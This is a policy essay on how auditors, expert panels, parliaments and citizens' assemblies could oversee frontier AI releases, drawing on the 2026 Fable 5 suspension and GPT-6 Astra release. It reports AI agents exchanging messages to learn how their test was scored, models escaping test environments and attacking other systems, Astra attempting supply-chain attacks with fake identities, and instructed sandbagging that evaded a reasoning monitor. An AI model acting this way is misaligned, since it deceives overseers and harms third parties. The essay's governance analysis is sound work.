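METR found that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Records of what the agents did can support that count, but they are weaker evidence of motive. METR wrote that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Their messages and reasoning traces can support that inference but can't prove it.

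Transcripts alone also can't show why the agents tended to behave this way. METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents therefore includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide. METR is now also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

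OpenAI could have refused to give outside investigators access. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether or not the manufacturer agrees, and it can issue subpoenas. The manufacturer's engineers help with the technical work, but the board writes the conclusions. It can't punish anyone or order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. The public gets an explanation of the accident and learns whether the government intends to act on the recommendations. No American agency has a similar duty to investigate accidents involving AI.

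Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing a finished model shortly before release, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound, because testing the final version is too late to prevent an attack that happened during development.

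An embedded evaluator might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's staff had at least as much access as any evaluator would get, and they took about a week to discover what their agents had done. An evaluator might have noticed earlier that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak, but that would have helped only if the company had listened.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to have their pollution audited every year. They chose and paid the auditors, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

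Over two years, the researchers followed 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

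Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' measurements put the figure at 59%. If the auditors never wrongly accused a plant, more than half of the plants they passed (52 of every 93) were over the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which is strong evidence that the incentives in the old system were a large part of the problem.

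The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A government that copied only the central fund couldn't count on the same result. The Illinois rule that an auditor's fee can't depend on the findings is weaker than anything tested in Gujarat, because the developer can still replace the auditor.

Central payment would be the easiest part to adopt for AI. Frontier developers could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire the auditors. But AI auditors also need access to developers' models. METR relies on donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A company could withdraw both after a harsh report, so auditors would need a legal right of access as well as independent funding.

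Random assignment would be harder because, while many auditors could measure smoke from a factory chimney, few organisations can test a frontier model, and most of them specialise. A draw could assign SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, to look for deceptive behaviour. A public body could instead choose among the groups qualified for a particular question and rotate them where there are enough. As more groups qualify, it could begin to choose at random.

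Repeating an auditor's work is also harder for AI. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant again and compare it with a legal limit. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR scored cheating, so two honest auditors could easily disagree. A second team could start with narrower checks, such as rerunning a sample of tests on the same model version with the same scoring rule, or finding out whether the first auditor had received the results of every test the company ran.

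The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to act on more truthful reports, because the pollution regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. If an auditor today found an American developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer could in most cases still release the model.

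## Should randomly chosen citizens have a say, and on which questions?

The auditors in Gujarat compared each chimney's smoke with a legal limit that somebody else had set. Frontier AI needs limits too, but experts can't work out from their technical training how much risk the public should bear. For now, developers set the limits in their safety frameworks. The House of Commons business committee wants ministers to set them. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot and have time to study the question, could also be asked.

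### Experts and the people who bear the risk

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had given a small group of officials and advisers the power to make decisions that could kill millions of people. He called rule by such a group "guardianship". Plato gave the classic defence of it, arguing that governing is a skill, like navigation, and belongs to those who have mastered it.

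Dahl replied that rulers need moral knowledge as well as technical knowledge. A physicist can estimate what a warhead would destroy, but nothing in physics shows how many civilian deaths a country may threaten to prevent a war. Technical knowledge is also narrow, so someone who understands missiles may know little about how a foreign government would react to them. Guardians may also come to serve their own interests once nobody can remove them. Dahl accepted that citizens must delegate many decisions to specialists, but he wanted citizens to keep enough control to take those decisions back.

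Suppose a model speeds up work on vaccines and also gives some help to people who want to make a biological weapon. Biologists can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority on whether the vaccines are worth the danger.

Another argument for popular control is that people should have a say in the risks they bear. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does but still needs the patient's consent. Releasing an AI model can harm even people who never use it, for example if it contributes to an attack on a hospital or an outbreak of disease. Nobody can ask each person for consent, but an assembly that mirrors the population can at least give them a collective say.

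The usual objections concern competence, speed and electoral mandate. On competence, Rose (2026), who formerly worked on governance at Meta, suggests in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the public define values and priorities, while experts put them into practice and handle matters beyond public view, such as national security. This is a good starting point, but values and facts are hard to separate. In an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, one group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. A sensible limit depends on how the errors affect people and how often human staff make similar errors, so members need an expert to explain what each limit would mean in practice before they can choose well.

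Speed is a harder problem to solve. An assembly takes months to organise, and a developer can release several models in that time. Assemblies are therefore better suited to setting rules for future models than to judging the latest one.

The electoral objection is that voters can remove a legislator but not someone chosen by lottery. This is a strong reason not to let a citizens' assembly overrule a parliament, but a much weaker reason for a developer to ignore the assembly, since nobody elected the developer either.

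### Would everyone else have to defer blindly?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont made a deeper objection in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020). If a government does whatever an assembly recommends, everybody outside the assembly has to obey a conclusion they had no part in reaching. Choosing members who resemble the public doesn't solve this, because the assembly is meant to change what they know and perhaps what they think. A citizen who disagrees with the result can't tell whether taking part would have changed her mind. Lafont concludes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many", which Petit and Oleart (2026) quote in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*.

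Defenders of assemblies point out that people already defer to juries, doctors and parliaments. They argue that deferring to an assembly isn't blind if its members have nothing to gain and publish their reasons. Lafont can answer that voters at least choose a party that shares some of their values, and can punish it at later elections.

A better reply is to let everyone vote on the assembly's proposal, as Ireland has done on constitutional questions. The assembly then supplies arguments for the public to consider when it decides. A country could hold a referendum on a lasting rule, such as a requirement that a public authority approve certain releases, but not on each frontier model.

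Lafont supports assemblies that inform public debate, for instance by showing that people who have studied a policy reject it. Her argument is therefore a reason not to give an assembly the power of consent, but it fits well with requiring ministers to respond to its recommendations. If a minister must publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation, other people can challenge those reasons. Most people currently defer to a developer's leadership on releases, and they have even less chance to examine its reasons than they would an assembly's.

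### From the draw to the vote

Organisers usually select citizens by lot in two stages. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would match the population as closely as possible in age, sex, education and political outlook.

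The adjustment is necessary because volunteers aren't typical of the public. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of those willing to attend. The weighted draw brought their share down to 37.5%. It was less successful with people on the political right, who made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members. Organisers also can't correct for traits they don't measure, such as how much somebody enjoys debating technology. Payment helps to bring in people who couldn't otherwise spare the time. Snohomish County's members received $500 each and childcare, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

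After hearing the witnesses, members draft proposals in small groups with help from trained facilitators, comment on one another's drafts and vote. Whoever sets the question and picks the witnesses strongly influences the result. Several Snohomish members wondered why they couldn't hear from the county staff whose use of AI they were writing rules for. The county said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. One member complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental cost of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on that subject, which the organisers agreed to print as an appendix.

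An assembly is small, so chance affects its votes. If 55% of the population would support a rule after hearing the evidence, a random group of 40 would still fail to produce a majority for it about one time in three, and a group of 100 nearly one time in five. A high threshold guards against passing a proposal by luck. In Snohomish County, a recommendation needed 80% support. If the county were evenly split, the chance of at least 24 of 29 random members agreeing would be less than one in 3,000. The true chance is higher because real members persuade one another and volunteer for their own reasons.

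A high threshold also lets a small minority block a proposal. One Snohomish recommendation was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It won 79% of the vote, which was one vote short of the threshold if all 29 members voted.

An opinion poll is cheaper than an assembly, usually reaches more people, and is the better guide to what the public thinks now. But it records what people think before they have studied the question, and Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals. An assembly suggests what people might think if they had time to learn. In the Swiss questionnaire, 31% thought the Swiss government should have the main responsibility for governing AI, and 27% didn't know who should. After four days of discussion,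 the assembly proposed a federal AI office.

A deliberative poll combines the two methods. Researchers survey a large sample of people, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then give them the same survey again. The participants don't have to write recommendations or agree on anything.

### What happened to the recommendations?

By November 2021, the OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies worldwide, according to DemocracyNext, a group that promotes them. The table covers the best-known national ones and several exercises on AI, including some that companies ran.

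| Exercise | Participants | Result | Who had to act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's constitutional convention, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | Proposals on marriage, the voting age and other matters | The government had to reply in parliament within four months |
| Ireland's citizens' assembly, 2016–18 | 99 citizens and a chair | Proposals on abortion and four other subjects | The government had to reply to each proposal in parliament |
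| France's climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 citizens | 149 proposals | Nobody by law, though the president had made a promise |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for training a model | Nobody |
| Meta's two forums on AI, 2023–24 | At least 1,500 people in several countries | Opinions before and after discussion | Nobody |
| Belgium's panel on AI, 2024 | 60 citizens | Nine key messages | Nobody |
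| Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 | 40 residents | 20 proposals | Nobody |
| Snohomish County's assembly on AI, 2026 | 29 residents | 35 recommendations | Nobody, though councillors said they would consider them |
| EU panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | About 150 citizens | 23 recommendations, some related to AI | Nobody, though the Commission said they would inform its work |

Ireland has the most impressive record. In the convention, 79% of members voted to allow same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters agreed in a 2015 referendum. In the later assembly, 64% of members recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. These results suggest that the members' views were not far from the public's. They don't prove that the assemblies changed the outcome,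 because Irish opinion had been moving in the same direction for years.

The Irish government could still drop proposals it didn't like. It accepted the convention's proposal for a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16 but never held one. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on another assembly's work. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the defeat doesn't show that voters would have rejected the original proposal.

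In France, the 150 members of the climate convention had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations. He rejected three immediately, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. His government weakened or dropped others, and a planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution was abandoned when the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on its wording. Parliament passed a substantial climate law in 2021, but the members gave the government's treatment of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of ten. Macron said that the proposals weren't holy scripture just because 150 citizens had written them. As an elected president he had a point,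 but he should have considered this before promising to send the proposals on unfiltered.

Belgium's panel on AI had even less chance to change a law. Its organisers sent out 16,000 invitations, Agence Europe (2024) reported, and the panel first met on 24 February 2024. The EU's member states had endorsed the final text of the AI Act three weeks earlier. The organiser Missions Publiques explains in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the members produced a vision of what is desirable in AI rather than a list of recommendations. Their messages included "help people without replacing them", which officials could accept without committing to any particular action. In the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the members asked decision-makers to follow up on their work and said they were surprised by how little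 interest the Belgian media had shown.

Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel, call it "citizenwashing". They argue that the organisers framed the discussion to support existing EU policy, which they think large technology companies had shaped. The timing supports the charge that the panel couldn't change much, and nobody had to follow its advice. But the panel was less obedient than "citizenwashing" implies. Its members warned that AI monopolies could endanger democracy, and the organisers admitted in a statement published by Press Club Brussels Europe that the AI Act didn't sufficiently reflect the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

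Companies have run larger exercises. Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on forums about AI chatbots and agents. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, counts 1,500 participants from six countries in two forums. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, puts the number at more than 1,000 in each. According to Siu, participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as companies kept them properly informed. She thinks voluntary experiments like these aren't enough.

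Anthropic's 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had a more direct technical effect. Participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's suggestions, but never met to deliberate. Anthropic then trained a model on the results, and it was less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own principles. Three years later, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its main model. Landemore, who has also advised OpenAI on public input, complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from some outside experts and the model itself, without another public exercise.

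Snohomish County's assembly was unusual among the AI exercises because it advised a legislature on decisions it had not yet made. The county council voted 3–1 to hold it, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), but five foundations paid for it, as Barrett and Greene report. They and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give the number of members as 40, probably the number selected, while KNKX counted 29. Members asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to leave final decisions to people, and to set up an oversight board. The council formally recognised their work in July, according to Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026), but adopting any of the 35 recommendations would be stronger evidence of the assembly's influence.

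More assemblies may follow. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee repeated its call for one on AI in June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in Britain. Ireland's experience suggests that before an assembly first meets, governments should settle which decision it will inform and when they will respond to it.

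### Four jobs for an assembly

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks: setting values and acceptable risk, diagnosing an incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing whether institutions acted properly.

An assembly is best suited to setting values and acceptable risk, provided the question is specific. Asking "What matters to you about AI?" tends to produce messages like Belgium's. Organisers could instead describe a model that helps hospitals find treatments but also gives a beginner real help in making a known biological weapon, with a filter that stops most but not all such requests. They could then ask whether the developer should offer the model to everyone, to vetted laboratories or to nobody. Assembly members could rank cases like these even without the data needed to set a numerical limit. A minister could turn the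 answer into a rule, and Parliament could question any departure from it.

Randomly chosen citizens are poorly suited to diagnosing an incident. Forty people meeting at weekends would have taken far longer than specialists to work out what OpenAI's agents were doing at Hugging Face, and would probably have understood less. Some of the material might also have helped other attackers.

An assembly can't choose a response during an emergency, but it can help write the rules beforehand. Before the US Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic in June 2026, for example, an assembly could have considered who may order a model's suspension, how soon they must publish their reasons, whether hospitals should keep access, and how long the suspension may last without a legislature's approval. Officials could then act within minutes under rules the assembly had debated.

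An assembly is well suited to reviewing conduct afterwards, because there is time and the question is partly moral. Members could consider whether a company warned the victims of an attack soon enough, or whether officials kept a suspension in place longer than necessary. They would need an investigator's findings, since an assembly normally can't demand documents itself.

They would also know how things had turned out, which could bias their judgment. In a 1995 experiment by the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of participants asked about a possible flood thought a city should pay for precautions. Among those told that the flood had happened, 57% thought the city should have taken them. An assembly could reduce this hindsight bias by first reading only what the decision-makers knew at the time and recording a view before learning the outcome.

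### Landemore's consultation of everyone

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, thinks a global assembly would take too long to organise if AI advances as quickly as some researchers expect. She proposes to start at once with the companies' own chatbots, in three stages:

1. OpenAI, Google, Meta and others use their models to ask the public what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months, showing where regions disagree.
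2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Over several years, local and national assemblies examine the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the draft.

The plan is attractive mainly because it would produce something even if time ran out after the first stage. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant each have about a billion monthly users, and no government can ask that many people questions in a week.

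But those users are not a random sample. The Swiss organisers had to correct for differences between volunteers and everyone else, and a chatbot consultation would also miss most people who refuse to use chatbots, some of whom are among AI's strongest opponents. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because the correction took more than a century in many countries.

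The summaries are another weakness. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose unusual views and exaggerate agreement. In his example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary folds them into a general heading or drops them. With hundreds of millions of answers, no human could read enough of them to notice such omissions. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to record their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control the models. Weinberg would show participants how the software had classified their answers and let them object. He would also bar any tool that failed an independent test of how well it preserves minority views.

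The companies would also have a large say in what to ask. A developer might be more willing to ask how polite its chatbot should be than whether to stop training its next model. An independent body should therefore write the questions and hold the raw answers.

Landemore expects the slower stages to replace the first draft before it becomes fixed. This seems optimistic, because the first stage is cheap for companies and would let them claim public approval, while the third needs money and authority from governments. Nobody would have to obey the final text, which she compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She thinks countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or computer chips, but those with the most chips would be the hardest to punish. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she later called for a global assembly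 on the pace of development. The campaign behind Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* wants citizens' deliberation to inform international talks.

### Frazier's council of 100

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving randomly chosen people more power over a narrower question. After a three-month briefing, a council of 100 Americans would serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions, which are written values and rules that a developer trains a model to follow. Developers, research organisations and universities could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three.

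The plan gives the council leverage without a new licensing system. A developer could refuse and lose the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. No assembly on AI has so far had comparable influence over developers.

The council would depend heavily on the federal testing institute, which was still called CAISI when Frazier wrote. The institute would play a central part in preparing the briefing, check the submitted texts, evaluate models trained on them and recall the council if AI capabilities changed. In 2026, the White House took closer control of the institute, which no longer publishes its assessments. A president who controlled the institute could influence the council without interfering in the random selection of its members. Congress could reduce this danger by having an independent panel prepare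 the briefing, using material from critics, government and industry.

Two years is also a long commitment. In Switzerland, only about a quarter of those who answered the questionnaire were willing to give up four days. Unless a full-time council paid well and the law protected its members' jobs, it would mostly attract people who had no job or could leave theirs. Lobbyists would also have time to target its members, whereas a group that meets for three weekends is hardly worth their effort.

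A more basic limit is that a constitution describes how a model should behave, which is little help in deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's agents knowingly broke safety instructions in the summer of 2026, so even a well-chosen constitution doesn't guarantee good conduct. Evaluators would need to check whether models follow the constitution the council chose, and models with dangerous abilities would need a separate rule.

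### What could members decide without seeing secrets?

Randomly chosen citizens don't need a security clearance to decide how much risk is acceptable. They can say what a developer should do if a model has a certain ability, and leave people with access to find out whether it does. They can also decide what a company must publish, how officials should choose "trusted partners", and who should answer for a mistake. These are all rules, and Dennis Thompson argued that the public should be able to debate rules even when their application has to stay secret.

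Secrets matter more when an assembly reviews a past decision, but juries show that ordinary people can handle them. At Erol Incedal's terrorism trial in London in 2014, the jurors heard all the evidence, including some that a few journalists could hear but not report and some given with no press present. They didn't need security clearance, although the Attorney General can authorise background checks on jurors in such cases. They couldn't agree on the main charge, and a second jury acquitted him of it in 2015. Under American rules, jurors don't need clearance to see classified evidence either. A judge may let the government replace a classified document with a summary, but only if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

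Courts protect commercial secrets in a similar way. In 2018, when the self-driving car company Waymo accused Uber of using its trade secrets, the judge sent the public out for parts of the testimony while the jury stayed.

An assembly is less likely than a jury to keep a secret because it has more members. If each person had a 1% chance of revealing the secret, a jury of 12 would leak it about 11% of the time and an assembly of 100 about 63% of the time. Vetting the members would lower the risk, but it would tend to exclude people with close ties to certain foreign countries, so the group would no longer mirror the population.

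A jury also doesn't have to explain its verdict. The public never learned why the second jury acquitted Incedal. People accept unexplained verdicts partly because a judge controls the evidence and both sides have lawyers to challenge it. An assembly's influence depends mostly on its reasons. If those reasons rested on secret evidence, everyone else would have to defer to it in the way Lafont objects to.

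The full assembly should therefore work from a public summary. A dozen members, drawn by lot, could compare the summary with the secret file. A cleared reviewer would explain the file to them, and they would have a legal duty not to disclose its contents. They would tell the others only whether the summary was fair and whether it left out anything that might change the assembly's decision. Even this group wouldn't need to see a working attack or the recipe for a virus, just as jurors in a poisoning trial don't have to learn how to make the poison.

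## Could these bodies take part in a release decision in time?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, far too soon for a citizens' assembly to meet and report. The Astra release and three other decisions in 2026 give an idea of how much time outsiders would have.

### Who knew what, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and held it back from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic says it briefed senior US officials, including some at CISA, before the launch. Anews reported that staff of the House Homeland Security Committee had their classified briefing only after the announcement.

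*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), an article on a small website, says that leaked material had hinted at the model two weeks earlier. Anthropic first sold a model of this strength on 9 June, so legislators had nine weeks to question the company in public about what was coming.

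Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day with strong filters. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

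Researchers at Amazon nevertheless got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, told the government before it told Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone and announced this the same day. Anthropic says the letter didn't specify the security concern.

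Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them, and that every model the company tried could write the exploit. If so, the suspension did little to protect the public. This evidence comes from the company the suspension hurt, but an independent tester could have checked it within days.

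On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that the company says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

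OpenAI was quicker to warn the public about GPT-6 Astra. It concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies involved.

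OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports findings from some of the outside testers. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a hardened browser, so a panel might have asked why the results differed. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

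On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

The behaviour itself had probably been public since launch day. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card described independent tests in which Astra attempted such attacks and created fake identities, although OpenAI's launch announcement left them out. The card's change log lists no later addition of this kind, but it shows that six days after the release OpenAI added a warning that passing its alignment tests without failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable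 in other settings.

The public knows least about the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which became known on 28 September. Two weeks later, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that the model "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", LBC reported. The quoted evidence doesn't cover when the tests took place or whether any outsider had seen the results.

| Decision | Who decided | Outsiders known to have been involved beforehand | Public notice before it took effect |
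|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Mythos Preview | Anthropic | US officials | None, apart from leaks |
| Suspend Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Amazon, whose report prompted it | None |
| Release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | US government, AISI, Irregular and others | 27 days |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None | None |

### How long each body needs

| Body | Recent example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
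| Auditors | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | About six weeks from the attack to their reports |
| Expert panel | The UN panel's brief on the same attack | About two months from OpenAI's disclosure |
| Parliamentary committee | The House of Commons business committee on AI security | Three weeks from invitation to hearing, eight to its report |
| Citizens' assembly | Frazier's proposed council of 100 | Three months for the briefing alone |

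Only the hearing would have fitted into Astra's 27 days. But most of these bodies had to decide what to ask, find evidence and negotiate access after the event. A body that has done this in advance can work much faster.

The US Food and Drug Administration's review of the first Covid-19 vaccine shows that an outside body can take part in an urgent decision. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020. A committee of outside experts met in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. It had announced in June that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and in October that it wanted a median of two months' follow-up data, so the committee could apply a known standard to evidence in a familiar form. The same speed would be harder to achieve for AI,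 because vaccine trials are easier to interpret than tests of a model that may detect that it is being tested.

### An illustrative 30-day procedure

The procedure below is an illustration that no government has adopted, and the day counts are estimates. It uses a 30-day period because that is the longest early access the June 2026 order allows the US government. It assumes that a law gives auditors access to the model and the developer's records.

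| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds of acceptable risk | Ministers, after a citizens' assembly and a parliamentary debate | 6 to 12 months earlier, with regular updates |
| Submit a standard evidence file | Developer | Day 0 |
| Check that the file is complete | Auditors | Days 1–2 |
| Test the main claims | Auditors | Days 3–16 |
| Write a short opinion | Cleared expert panel | Days 17–21 |
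| Decide and publish reasons | Developer or regulator | Days 22–26 |
| Resolve disputes and repeat tests | All of them | Days 27–30 |
| Review the decision in public | Parliamentary committee, sometimes an assembly | Starting within 90 days of release |

The thresholds have to be set first because four weeks is too short for a useful public debate about acceptable risk. Panel members would also need their clearances and conflict-of-interest checks before the first file arrived.

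The evidence file would contain the exact version of the model, with and without safeguards, and a list of every test the developer had run. It would also include the raw transcripts, records of incidents during internal use, and the plan for who gets access. OpenAI already writes much of this down. Its leadership used an internal Safeguards Report to approve Astra's launch. The system card contains only a summary of that report because the full version has details that could help attackers. Auditors and the panel would read the full report.

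In two weeks, auditors could rerun a random sample of the tests, try to get past the safeguards and read the incident records. A random sample of 30 results would include at least one false result 96% of the time if the developer had misreported one in ten, but only 45% of the time if it had misreported one in fifty. Auditors should therefore check all the results that matter most to the decision and sample the rest.

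The panel's opinion could be two pages long. In it, the panel would state whether the model crosses a threshold, whether the evidence supports the developer's claims about its safeguards, what remains unknown, and how many members voted each way. The decision-maker would have to respond before the release.

Several things would not fit into 30 days:

- Laboratory studies of how much a model helps people carry out biological work
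- Long investigations such as Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI
- A committee inquiry or a citizens' assembly
- Retraining a model that fails

If auditors found a serious problem, the waiting period before release would have to be extended. American merger law works this way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. The authorities can demand more information and extend the wait, but in recent years they have done so for only about one merger in fifty. A similar rule for AI would let developers release most models on time, but only if officials reserved extensions for difficult cases.

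The procedure also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed auditor lets models through unreviewed, but if it counts as refusal, the auditor can block a safe model indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would let the developer make a limited release it can reverse, but not publish the model's weights.

More time would not solve all of the auditors' problems. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model like Astra trying to hide its abilities. There is no evidence that Astra does this without instructions, but auditors would have less reason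 to trust a low score.

#### Applying it to Astra and Fable

If OpenAI had submitted a complete file on 7 August, the 30 days would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual release. But OpenAI was still strengthening Astra's safeguards in August. If it had submitted the file on 1 September, when it confirmed the Critical rating, a decision would have come by 1 October, four weeks after the release.

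Splitting the work would save time. Auditors could have started testing Astra's abilities on 7 August and left only the safeguards and the final version for September. A decision might then have come in mid-September. The panel would have seen the tests in which Astra attacked software suppliers, and OpenAI would have had to respond to them in public. OpenAI could still have argued that the filters in place for customers make such attacks unlikely.

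The 30-day procedure would have been too slow for Fable, because the government wanted to act at once. It kept its controls in place for 18 days. An emergency version could allow an immediate suspension but require written reasons within two days and a panel opinion within a week. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards. The scale measures how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things.

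#### Enough auditors to meet the deadline

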